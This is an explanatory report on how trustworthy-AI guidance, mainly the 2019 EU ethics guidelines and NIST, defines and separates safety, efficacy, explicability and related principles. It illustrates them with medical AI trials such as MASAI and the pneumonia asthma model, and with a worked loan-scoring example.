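# How guidance on trustworthy AI defines and separates its principles: safety, efficacy, explicability, accountability, bias, fairness and equity

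## Where the principles come from and how the European guidelines arrange them

Guidance on trustworthy AI consists of documents in which governments, international organisations and expert groups set out the conditions that AI systems and the people behind them should meet. Most of these documents are not binding, but they share a vocabulary: an AI system should be safe, it should work, people should be able to understand it, someone should answer for what it does, and it should treat people fairly. The High-Level Expert Group on AI (the Expert Group), 52 experts appointed by the European Commission in June 2018, published the most influential list, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (the 2019 Guidelines), on 8 April 2019.

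Seven ideas from this literature are easy to name and hard to keep apart. Authors define one by means of another, or file it under another, and two documents can use the same word for different things. In one line each:

- Safety: the system does not cause unacceptable harm.
- Efficacy: the system produces its intended benefit under controlled conditions. (Effectiveness is the same thing in ordinary use.)
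- Explicability: people can understand the system's workings, its purpose and its decisions.
- Accountability: an identifiable party must answer to someone for the system and face consequences.
- Bias: a systematic deviation from a stated standard, which may or may not be wrong.
- Fairness: just treatment of people, both in what they receive and in how others make decisions about them.
- Equity: adjusting treatment to people's different needs or starting points, as opposed to treating everyone alike.

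Unlike the other six principles, which a designer might aim for, bias is a deviation that only sometimes matters.

### The four principles of medical ethics

Much of the vocabulary of trustworthy AI comes from medicine. In 1979 the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which organised the moral problems of treatment and research around four principles. Beneficence is the duty to act for the patient's benefit. Non-maleficence is the duty not to do harm. Autonomy is the patient's right to decide about their own treatment. Justice concerns distribution, for example who gets a scarce organ or a place in a drug trial. Beauchamp and Childress did not rank the four principles. Each one holds unless it conflicts with another, and then someone has to weigh them in that case.

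Beneficence and non-maleficence are separate duties, because a doctor can fulfill one without the other. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy does some harm in order to help, while one who never treats anyone avoids that harm but does no good.

### Forty-seven AI principles under five headings

By early 2018 several organisations had published overlapping but different lists of principles for AI. AI4People, a project of the European institute Atomium-EISMD, set out to merge them. The project's paper, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018), draws on six documents: the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration, the *Ethically Aligned Design* of the engineering association IEEE, a statement by the Commission's advisory group on ethics in science, a report by a House of Lords committee, and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, academics and civil society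 groups. Together they contain 47 principles. The paper compares these with the four principles from medicine and concludes that the medical principles suit AI "surprisingly well" but do not cover everything.

Beneficence covered calls for AI to serve well-being or the common good. Non-maleficence covered privacy, which five of the six documents list as a separate principle, and warnings about an AI arms race. Autonomy included the idea that people should choose which decisions to hand to machines and keep the power to take them back. Justice was the most varied category, with three aims: using AI to correct past wrongs such as discrimination, sharing the benefits of AI, and preventing new harms such as damage to existing social structures.

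That last item would fit equally well under non-maleficence. Floridi and his co-authors took their headings from bioethics and then sorted the principles under them, and headings this broad can hold many different principles. The total also depends on what is counted. *Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework*, an earlier version of the same synthesis by Cowls and Floridi, reached the same five headings from five documents and 44 principles, after leaving out five Asilomar principles on the conduct of research. The synthesis is therefore decent evidence that people who wrote about AI ethics in 2017 and 2018 had similar worries, but weak evidence that the headings mark separate duties.

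The fifth principle, explicability, was new. Floridi and colleagues found some demand in all six documents that people be able to understand how AI systems reach decisions and hold someone to account for them. This was called "transparency" in the Asilomar principles, "accountability" in the statement by the Commission's ethics advisers, and "intelligibility" in the House of Lords report. Floridi and colleagues combined these demands under explicability, which covers both how a system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible for the way it works (accountability). They argue that explicability serves the other four principles, since people need some understanding of what a system does to tell whether it does good or harm. Critics have since disputed whether this makes it a principle in its own right. Accountability therefore entered the European discussion as part of explicability, though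 it was later separated from it.

### The 2019 Guidelines, level by level

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published on 18 December, adopted the five principles of the AI4People paper about three weeks after that paper appeared, and cited Beauchamp and Childress in a footnote. *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (Rugani, 2023) recounts that the Commission chose the group's members from nearly 500 applicants. Several of them had co-written the AI4People paper, including Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. The final guidelines followed in April 2019 and have four levels, from abstract to concrete.

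The European guidelines divide trustworthy AI into three top-level components. It is lawful, meaning that it complies with applicable laws; ethical, meaning that it adheres to ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and socially, because a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well. The Expert Group calls each component necessary but not sufficient on its own. The guidelines give guidance on the ethical and robust components and assume compliance with the law.

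The Expert Group places four principles below the components and bases them on fundamental rights, in particular those in the EU's Charter. Respect for human autonomy means that people who interact with an AI system keep control over their own lives, free of coercion, deception and manipulation. Prevention of harm means that AI systems neither cause harm nor make it worse. Fairness means that benefits and burdens are distributed justly, without unfair bias or discrimination, and that people can contest a decision and obtain redress. Explicability means that processes are transparent, that developers and users are open about a system's capabilities and purpose, and that people affected by a decision can, as far as possible, get an explanation of it.

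The third level consists of seven requirements, which are more concrete conditions for a system and the organisation that runs it. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smuha, who coordinated the Expert Group at the Commission, lists what each requirement includes. The right-hand column gives the principle that the group names when it introduces each requirement.

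| Requirement | What it includes | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | Respect for human autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security against attacks, a plan for failures, general safety, and results that are accurate, reliable and reproducible | Prevention of harm |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, quality and integrity of data, access to data | Prevention of harm |
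| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication | Explicability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias, accessibility and universal design, stakeholder participation | Fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, society and democracy | Fairness and prevention of harm |
| Accountability | Auditability, minimising and reporting negative impact, trade-offs, redress | Fairness |

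The Expert Group links its principles to its requirements loosely, mostly with phrases such as "closely linked", and does not argue step by step from one to the other. Prevention of harm and fairness are each linked to three requirements, while explicability and autonomy are each linked to one.

The last row matters most for telling the ideas apart. AI4People treated accountability as half of explicability. The 2019 Guidelines make it a separate requirement and name fairness as the principle behind it. The move makes sense because redress is part of both the accountability requirement and the procedural side of fairness. Still, the two expert texts place the same idea under different principles, although they were written within five months of each other and have authors in common. In the draft that came between them, the Expert Group called for accountability under autonomy, justice and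 explicability.

The bottom level is an assessment list, a set of questions an organisation can use to check each requirement. One question in the draft is "Who is accountable if things go wrong?" According to the European Commission's web page for *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), organisations tried out the list between June and December 2019, and the Expert Group issued a final version, known as ALTAI, in July 2020.

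### What changed between the draft and the final text

The draft drew more than 500 comments in a six-week consultation. One complaint was that it did not separate law from ethics, since the first of its two components, "ethical purpose", covered fundamental rights, regulation and moral principles. Commenters feared that companies could offer good ethics as a substitute for obeying the law. According to Smuha, the group set up a small legal task force to review the text, and "lawful" and "ethical" became separate components.

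The guidelines dropped beneficence, reducing the list of principles from five to four. They also renamed non-maleficence "prevention of harm" and justice "fairness", with little change in substance. Smuha counts the inclusion of beneficence among the most controversial points in the group, and adds that opinion did not divide along the lines of industry, academia and civil society. Without it, a system that helped nobody could satisfy all four principles if it did no harm, treated people fairly, left them in control and could be explained. Part of beneficence remains one level below the principles, in the requirement on societal and environmental well-being, which the European Commission summarises as a demand that AI benefit all human beings, including future generations. However, the Expert Group ties that requirement to fairness and prevention of harm, as the final scheme has no principle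 of doing good.

The Expert Group reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven, mainly by merging them. It combined privacy with data governance, non-discrimination with design for all, human oversight with respect for autonomy, and robustness with safety. Societal and environmental well-being was the only new heading. The draft had listed its requirements alphabetically to stress that they were equally important, so accountability's move from first place to seventh does not mean it became less important.

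Commenters also asked what to do when principles conflict. According to the draft, there was "no set way" to handle such cases. The final text has a section on trade-offs, under which some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form.

Some of the changes were political. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports the view of Ursula Pachl, a consumer advocate in the group, that the head of the industry association Digitaleurope made sure the term "red lines" was removed from the document. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment. Smuha gives a more harmonious account, in which no stakeholder group could impose its view because the group worked by consensus, and no member used the right to file a dissent. Pachl and Smuha both had a stake in the story. In either account, 52 people with different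 interests negotiated this list in nine months, so it would be a mistake to read its headings as the result of a philosophical analysis. Smuha also mentions that the word "bias" meant different things to the computer scientists and the ethicists, which caused trouble. The draft's glossary defined it as "a prejudice for or against something or somebody", which is far narrower than a statistician's use of the word.

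### Where the seven ideas sit in the European list

The seven ideas are not all at the same level in the European guidelines. Explicability and fairness are principles, and fairness also appears in the name of a requirement. Accountability is a requirement on its own, while safety is paired with technical robustness in another. Bias appears only as "unfair bias", an item within a requirement.

The guidelines have no heading for efficacy or equity. In medicine, efficacy fits most naturally under beneficence, because a treatment that does not work does the patient no good, but the Expert Group had removed beneficence. The parts of efficacy that remain fall under accuracy, reliability and safety. The draft defined safety as ensuring that a system will "do what it is supposed to do, without harming users", which makes working properly and avoiding harm a single requirement.

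The idea of equity appears in the draft more than the word does. Under "design for all", the draft rejected a one-size-fits-all approach and asked designers to consider the whole range of human abilities, which is a demand for equity. A few pages earlier, it explained equality as treating everyone the same, "regardless of whether they are in a similar situation", which is close to the opposite. The Expert Group did not discuss how the two ideas relate.

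The terms for the two levels are not used consistently. Recital 27, an introductory paragraph of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, refers to the seven requirements of the 2019 Guidelines as "seven non-binding ethical principles". The phrase "the European principles" can therefore mean either the list of four or the list of seven. In this report, "principle" means a general moral norm, of which the 2019 Guidelines name four, and "requirement" means one of the seven more concrete conditions.

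Six other documents draw the lines in their own ways:

- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024.
- The World Health Organization published its guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health in June 2021.
- The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021.
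- The standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary of AI terms, in July 2022.
- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.
- The European Union adopted the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, on 13 June 2024; it is the only one of the six that is binding law.

### Four questions for telling two principles apart

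Separate headings are poor evidence that two ideas are distinct, given how the headings came about. Asking four questions about any pair is a better test.

1. Does one definition mention the other? If nobody can state what the first idea means without using the second, the two are not independent in meaning.
2. Can a system satisfy one and fail the other? A single realistic example is enough to show that meeting the first does not guarantee the second. The example has to run in both directions before the two count as fully independent.
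3. Does each rest on its own moral reason? Two conditions may be different in practice and still matter for the same reason, or one may matter only because it helps to secure the other.
4. Does checking each one take different evidence? If the same test settles both, an organisation gains little from treating them as two requirements.

Privacy and accessibility meet every test for separate principles. Neither definition refers to the other. A hospital's booking app can encrypt every record but be useless to a blind patient, or work well for that patient but leak the records. Privacy protects people's control over information about themselves, while accessibility protects their chance to take part. An auditor checks privacy by tracing where the data goes, and accessibility by watching disabled people use the app.

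Accuracy and reproducibility share a requirement in the 2019 Guidelines and serve much the same moral purpose, which is to spare people the effects of error. The draft explains reproducibility in terms of accuracy, saying that independent evaluators should be able to confirm and reproduce the accuracy of results. But they are different properties, since a program that returns the same wrong diagnosis on every run is reproducible but inaccurate. A developer therefore has to test for both, measuring accuracy against known correct answers and reproducibility by running the system again.

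## Safety and efficacy: not causing harm, and doing what the system is for

The Expert Group (AI HLEG) ties its requirement of technical robustness and safety to the prevention of harm. It asks developers to take a preventative approach to risk, so that systems "reliably behave as intended while minimising unintentional and unexpected harm", and to prevent unacceptable harm. The requirement covers both mental and physical integrity. The group's 2018 draft also included financial and social harms.

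The American definition of safety is narrower than the European one. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the Risk Management Framework, takes its definition from an international standard. A system is safe if, "under defined conditions", it does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Someone therefore has to define the conditions first, and a driving system can be safe on motorways but unsafe in town. A system that creates danger is unsafe even if no harm results, as when a self-driving car runs a red light and hits nobody. A chatbot that humiliates its users might still meet NIST's definition, but not the European one. NIST is currently revising the framework.

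### Safety, security, robustness, accuracy and reliability

The 2019 Guidelines put several technical properties under the same heading as safety. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) separates them into sets of questions on general safety, on security, on accuracy, and on reliability, fall-back plans and reproducibility. The definitions below follow NIST, and the examples all concern a program that reads mammograms, the X-ray images used to screen for breast cancer.

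| Property | What it requires | How the program could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Results close to the true values | It misses tumours that are visible in the image |
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | It crashes every few days |
| Robustness | Keeping up its performance in varied circumstances | It does well with one maker's scanner and badly with another's |
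| Security | Protecting the system and its data against unauthorised access and use | An intruder changes the risk scores |
| Safety | Not endangering life, health, property or the environment | It flags so many harmless spots that healthy women have biopsies |

The Expert Group grouped the first four failures with safety because any of them could hurt a patient. But an accurate system can be dangerous, like a chatbot that gives correct instructions for making a poison, and an inaccurate one can be harmless, like a music service that keeps misjudging its listeners' taste. An accuracy percentage counts every mistake equally, whereas safety depends on which mistakes a system makes and who suffers from them. NIST similarly asks people who measure accuracy to consider that some types of failure cause greater harm.

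### What medicine means by efficacy and effectiveness

Medical researchers typically measure efficacy in a trial with selected patients and well-trained staff. Effectiveness is how well a treatment works in ordinary practice, where patients forget their pills and doctors are in a hurry. A drug can have high efficacy and low effectiveness if its side effects make most people stop taking it. An AI tool can lose its benefit in similar ways, for instance when nurses learn to ignore its alarms.

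Safety and efficacy both describe a difference in outcomes between people who get the treatment and comparable people who do not. Accuracy describes only how well a system's output matches the truth, and a developer can measure it on old records without treating anyone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which giving doctors a model more accurate than they were produced no detectable benefit. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference well within chance. The model alone scored 92%. The trial is good evidence that a tool's benefit can't be inferred from its accuracy, but it is poor evidence about what current systems can do for doctors, because it was a single trial of a model that is now several generations old.

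A sepsis warning system already in use in American hospitals did worse. Sánchez reports that outside researchers measured its AUC, a common score for risk models, at 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to Hackstadt, in *Beyond Explainability*, the system also relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. Even a correct warning based on such signs may give the doctor no new information.

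### Medical device rules ask for both

Software that a manufacturer intends for diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device, and regulators in Europe and North America assess both whether a device is safe and whether it works. Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, performance is the device's ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer states. Clinical benefit is a positive effect on a person's health, shown by a measurable outcome that matters to patients, or a positive effect on patient management or public health. Safety means that any remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefits. The manufacturer must support all three with a clinical evaluation.

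The regulation lets outcomes "related to diagnosis" count as clinical benefit. The manufacturer of a diagnostic program may therefore claim correct diagnosis as the program's only benefit, even though in medicine a correct diagnosis does not always benefit the patient.

American law uses the phrase "safety and effectiveness". Under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, and effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. Some of the evidence comes from controlled trials, so "effectiveness" here often means what a medical researcher would call efficacy. The FDA often applies both tests indirectly, because most AI devices enter the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent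 to one already on sale. Hackstadt notes that the FDA exempted certain clinical decision support tools from regulation in January 2026.

Both sets of rules define safety by reference to benefit, so safety and efficacy are not fully independent in meaning. A one in a thousand risk of serious bleeding may be acceptable in a device that finds early cancers, but not in one that finds nothing. The European definition of safety implies this weighing of risk against benefit through the word "unacceptable". An investigator can count injuries without knowing what good a device does, but needs some information about efficacy to decide whether that number is tolerable.

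### A European list without efficacy

The 2019 Guidelines contain nothing like clinical benefit, only partly because they dropped the draft's principle of beneficence. Under that principle, AI should improve "individual and collective wellbeing", and the examples included the protection of democracy and the UN's development goals. The principle concerned the ends people should use AI for, so a developer with a worthy aim could have claimed to satisfy it without showing that the product achieved the aim.

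Accuracy and intended behaviour, which the final list keeps, do not guarantee efficacy, and neither do the accuracy and robustness that the AI Act requires of high-risk systems. For example, a program might score job applicants from video interviews and predict almost perfectly the scores that the company's own recruiters would have given. The program is accurate and behaves as intended, but if the recruiters' scores are unrelated to how well people later do the job, it does not help the company hire better people, and it turns away good applicants faster than before.

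NIST's concept of validity is closer to efficacy, since it requires objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. But the test is only as demanding as the written requirements. For example, the interview program could pass if its maker required only that it agree with the company's recruiters.

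The argument for leaving efficacy out of ethics guidelines holds where the buyer of a system is also the person it affects. A spam filter that does not work wastes the buyer's money, but the buyer can complain or switch to another product without help from a guideline. The argument does not hold for job applicants and hospital patients, because they did not choose the system used on them and cannot return it.

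### The pneumonia model

A research project in the 1990s produced a well-known example of an accurate model that would have been dangerous to use. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts the project and returns to the problem with newer methods.

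The most accurate models in the project were neural networks. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients. A program that learned readable rules from the same kind of data had produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general. A neural network trained on these records had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could inspect the network to check.

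Caruana and his co-authors then used the records of 14,199 patients to train a model whose structure lets a doctor see how much each factor adds to the predicted risk. It scored 0.858, slightly higher than a random forest (a less readable method that combines many decision trees) at 0.846 and logistic regression at 0.843. It also treated asthma as protective, but this time a doctor could find and correct the error.

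The asthma rule was a true statement about the data. The models estimated

P(death | the patient's characteristics, the care such patients usually receive),

while the decision about admission depends on

P(death | the patient's characteristics, treatment at home).

Patients with asthma usually received intensive care, so the two probabilities are far apart for them. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those hospitals had treated their asthma patients just as aggressively. The rule would even have raised the model's test score, and collecting more records of the same kind would only have strengthened the rule.

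High accuracy therefore did not show that the model was effective or safe. The model was meant to keep low-risk patients out of hospital without increasing deaths, which an AUC does not measure. Testing that would have required letting the model influence admissions and comparing the results with those of doctors working without it. Safety depended on what would happen to patients with asthma if the model classed them as low-risk and a hospital sent them home.

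The model could also have been efficacious but unsafe. If, for example, better decisions about other patients had hypothetically saved thirty lives a year while ten patients with asthma had died at home, the model would have reduced deaths overall. It would have been efficacious by that measure, but unsafe for patients with asthma, whom any doctor could have identified in advance.

### A randomised trial: AI in Swedish breast screening

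The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) provides the kind of comparison that the pneumonia project lacked. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to one supported by AI.

In the AI-supported procedure described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas in the image. Radiologists made every decision to call a woman back for further tests.

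The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning that it tested whether the new procedure was at most a set amount worse than the old one. The limit was 20% more interval cancers.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with figures from the trial's two earlier analyses.

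| Result | With AI | Without AI | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Efficacy and safety |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Efficacy |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% | Efficacy |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% | Safety |
| In situ cancers found, among the first 80,000 women | 60 | 38 | Uncertain |
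| Readings by radiologists, among the first 80,000 women | 46,345 | 83,231 | Efficacy, for the health service |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that range is below 1.20, so the new procedure passed the test. The range also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* nevertheless announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The counts are correct, but a difference of eleven cases among more than 100,000 women could easily be due to chance. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel also described the 12% reduction as non-significant, though it still called the trial a milestone.

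The evidence on detection is stronger. The increase from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women is too large to attribute to chance, and specificity did not fall. However, finding more cancers is a benefit only if earlier treatment helps the women, and it may not for some in situ cancers. These are abnormal cells that have not spread beyond where they began, and some never would. Screening harms a woman if it leads to surgery for one of those, but it may save her life if her in situ cancer would have become invasive. Lång and colleagues acknowledge that the extra cases could be concerning for this reason. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses included overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an outcome.

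Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that the team had demonstrated "clinical safety, accuracy and effectiveness". The claim about accuracy is well supported, and the one about safety holds for missed cancers and false alarms, but it is still open for overdiagnosis. The trial tested effectiveness in conditions much closer to everyday practice than most trials do, because it ran inside the normal screening programme and only 0.2% of the women who came for screening opted out. But all the readings took place at one hospital unit, with one AI program, and 15 of the 16 radiologists had more than two years of experience in breast imaging.

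There is also evidence from more varied settings, but its design is weaker. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* followed AI in routine use. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, it covered 463,094 women, and radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same share of women. The study did not assign women to the groups at random, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. A bigger trial in Britain has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will last three years.

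### Is an ineffective system unsafe?

Lång and colleagues called their 2023 paper a "clinical safety analysis" and used a cancer detection rate as the safety limit. The existing programme found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and they could have halted the trial if the AI-supported procedure had found only 3. They had good reason to treat detection as a matter of safety as well as benefit, because the women would otherwise have had two radiologists looking at every image. If the new procedure misses a woman's cancer that the old one would have found, the switch has harmed her.

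A critic could argue that efficacy is just part of safety, because a system that doesn't work takes the place of something that does. For example, an app that wrongly reassures people about their symptoms harms those who would otherwise have seen a doctor.

For systems that replace existing care, the critic is right. The 20% margin in MASAI shows how closely safety and efficacy are connected in such cases. At the control group's rate, it would have allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The researchers say they chose it with radiologists' workload in mind, so in effect they decided how much extra harm would be acceptable in return for reducing that workload.

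But many systems don't replace anything. The doctors in the GPT-4 trial could still use their own judgement, and they scored about as well with the model as without it, so the tool did them no measurable good or harm. Calling every ineffective add-on unsafe would also make it harder for a hospital to tell which products it should stop paying for and which it should switch off immediately.

Harm and lack of benefit also show up in different evidence, even when a system works. In colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera, and software can highlight suspicious growths in the video. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, such software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Sánchez also describes a study in which doctors' detection rate without such software fell from 28.4% to 22.4%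 after its use became routine. Something else may have changed between the two measurements. But if the decline is real, a trial that only measures performance with the software switched on could not have detected it, regardless of the trial's size.

A trial can be large enough to show a benefit but too small to rule out a rare harm. If none of n patients suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). In the colonoscopy trial, roughly 340 patients had the software, which was enough to show a benefit that appears in one patient in seven. But even if none of them had suffered a given complication, the trial could have ruled out only rates above about 9 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate of one in 5,000 would take about 15,000 patients without a single case.

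A developer who wants to replace existing care therefore has to show, as a matter of safety, that the new system works about as well as the care it replaces. That comparison does not cover other harms. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening met this standard for interval cancers, but researchers will still have to follow the women through later screening rounds to learn whether the 22 additional in situ cancers were caught early or diagnosed unnecessarily.

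## What explicability means, and how it differs from transparency and explainability

The researchers on the pneumonia project did not use neural networks on patients because nobody could check what a network had learned. The principle of explicability in the 2019 Guidelines addresses opaque systems like these. It calls for transparent processes, openness about capabilities and purpose, and, where possible, explanations of decisions for everyone they affect, even indirectly. The Expert Group reasons that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information.

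The group accepts that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For these "black box" models, it suggests three alternatives. The first is traceability, which means documenting the data and steps behind a decision so that someone can reconstruct it later. The second is auditability, which means that an assessor can examine the data, algorithm and design. The third is open communication about the system's capabilities. How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious a wrong output would be. The guidelines contrast a system that makes poor shopping recommendations with one that assesses whether a prisoner should get parole.

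The substitutes only partly serve the group's reason for the principle. An auditor with access to a bank's records may find that its program treats some customers badly, but a customer who has just been refused a loan still doesn't know what to argue. French radiologists took a stricter position in one of the seven statements on AI by radiology associations that Ursin and colleagues (2021) reviewed. They said that a doctor must not use an algorithm, even as a second opinion, if the doctor cannot explain its result to the patient. Taken literally, that rule could have kept the program in the MASAI trial out of Swedish breast screening, if the radiologists could not explain its risk scores. The European rule would allow such a program if it had good records and audits.

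### A broader meaning that includes responsibility

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) keep the AI4People paper's broader meaning of explicability, which joins intelligibility ("How does it work?") to accountability. They want systems to be intelligible both to experts, such as engineers, and to non-experts, such as patients. They include accountability because holding someone to account for a serious harm requires some understanding of why it occurred.

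This is a good argument that intelligibility helps accountability, but they are still separate ideas. A bank might explain exactly how its program reached a wrong result while it and its software supplier each hold the other responsible. Or the bank might accept responsibility and pay compensation for an error that nobody can explain.

The Expert Group defines explicability more narrowly, leaving out the question of who is responsible. This does not fully separate explicability from accountability, because the group includes auditability both as one of the substitutes for explanation and as part of its accountability requirement. There is also disagreement over whether explicability should be a principle at all.

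### Disclosing information and making it understood

Ursin and colleagues separate transparency from explainability by the duties they create. At a minimum, transparency is mostly a duty not to withhold information. Explainability adds a duty to deliver the information and to make a real effort to ensure people understand it.

Transparency and explainability can each exist without the other. A bank that publishes all its code is transparent, but most of its customers will learn nothing from the code. Another bank might explain each loan refusal clearly while hiding how often its program turns away people who would have repaid. An auditor can check transparency by comparing what the bank discloses with its internal records, but has to find out what customers understood to check explainability.

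Explainability therefore depends on the audience. The software architecture site arc42 quotes a definition by Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) that makes this precise:

A system is explainable with respect to an aspect X, for an addressee A in a context C, if and only if someone or something can give A information that enables A to understand X in C.

On this definition, whether a model is explainable depends on who wants the explanation and what they want explained. A credit model may be explainable to an engineer looking for a bug but not to the customer, or the engineer may be able to explain one refusal but not how the model behaves overall. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, similarly advises organisations in *What goes into an explanation?* to fit the detail and language to what the recipient already knows.

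The international standards have moved in this direction. The 2022 definition of explainability, which the technology trade association ITI (2022) adopted for its guidance, required a system to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. The ISO/IEC (2025) technical specification on explainability defines it as the property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. It treats transparency as a separate property, the communication of appropriate information to the relevant stakeholders. The 2022 wording on transparency required only that the information be "made available", so it might have allowed a notice buried on a website that would probably not meet the new definition.

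NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* assigns a question to each of three terms. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made that decision and what the output means to the user. The scheme is easy to remember, but other bodies do not follow it:

- ITI says that explainability answers "why", which is NIST's question for interpretability.
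- ISO/IEC make no distinction between explainability and interpretability. They do use "intrinsic interpretability" for a model whose structure people can read, and note that a structure of millions of parameters usually fails this test.
- The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, treats interpretability as a part of transparency.
- In an earlier draft, NIST (2021) asked of transparency whether a system's output was sufficient to evaluate compliance, which is a different question from what happened.

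The radiology statements vary even more. Ursin and colleagues found that some used "transparency" to mean disclosing competing interests, while others used it to mean getting patients' consent to using their data for training. Anyone who finds one of these words in a guideline therefore has to check what the organisation is asking for, and for whom.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a simple program to decide on personal loans. The program calculates

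score = 430 + 0.05 × monthly income in euros + 10 × years in current job − 3 × percentage of income spent on debt − 40 × missed payments in the past two years,

and the bank lends to anyone who scores 500 or more. An applicant earns €3,000 a month, has been in the same job for two years, spends 30% of that income on debt and has missed one payment. The score is 430 + 150 + 20 − 90 − 40 = 470, so the bank refuses.

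The table uses NIST's sense of interpretability and Floridi and Cowls's sense of intelligibility.

| Term | What would satisfy it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The bank discloses that a program scores applications, which data it uses and how often it is wrong | A letter that mentions only "our lending criteria" |
| Traceability | The bank can retrieve the data, the version of the program and the score behind this refusal | The bank kept the letter but overwrote the program |
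| Explainability | The applicant learns which facts lowered the score, in terms they can follow | The bank sends the applicant the program's source code |
| Interpretability | The loan officer knows what risk of default a score of 470 represents | The loan officer sees "470" and a red light |
| Intelligibility | Customers and engineers can each follow how the scoring works, at their own level | Only the supplier's engineers can follow it |

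The bank could make its decision traceable without telling the applicant anything, because traceability is meant to let someone reconstruct the decision later. Intelligibility overlaps heavily with explainability. The main difference is that an explanation can cover just this refusal, which ISO/IEC call a local explanation, whereas answering the intelligibility question, "How does it work?", usually requires a global explanation of how the program typically operates.

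The bank can explain the refusal itself in at least two ways. One is a feature-based explanation, which shows how much each input contributed to the result. This requires a baseline to compare the applicant with, which here is the bank's average applicant, who scores 555.

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €3,000 | €2,600 | +20 |
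| Years in current job | 2 | 5 | −30 |
| Income spent on debt | 30% | 15% | −45 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.25 | −30 |

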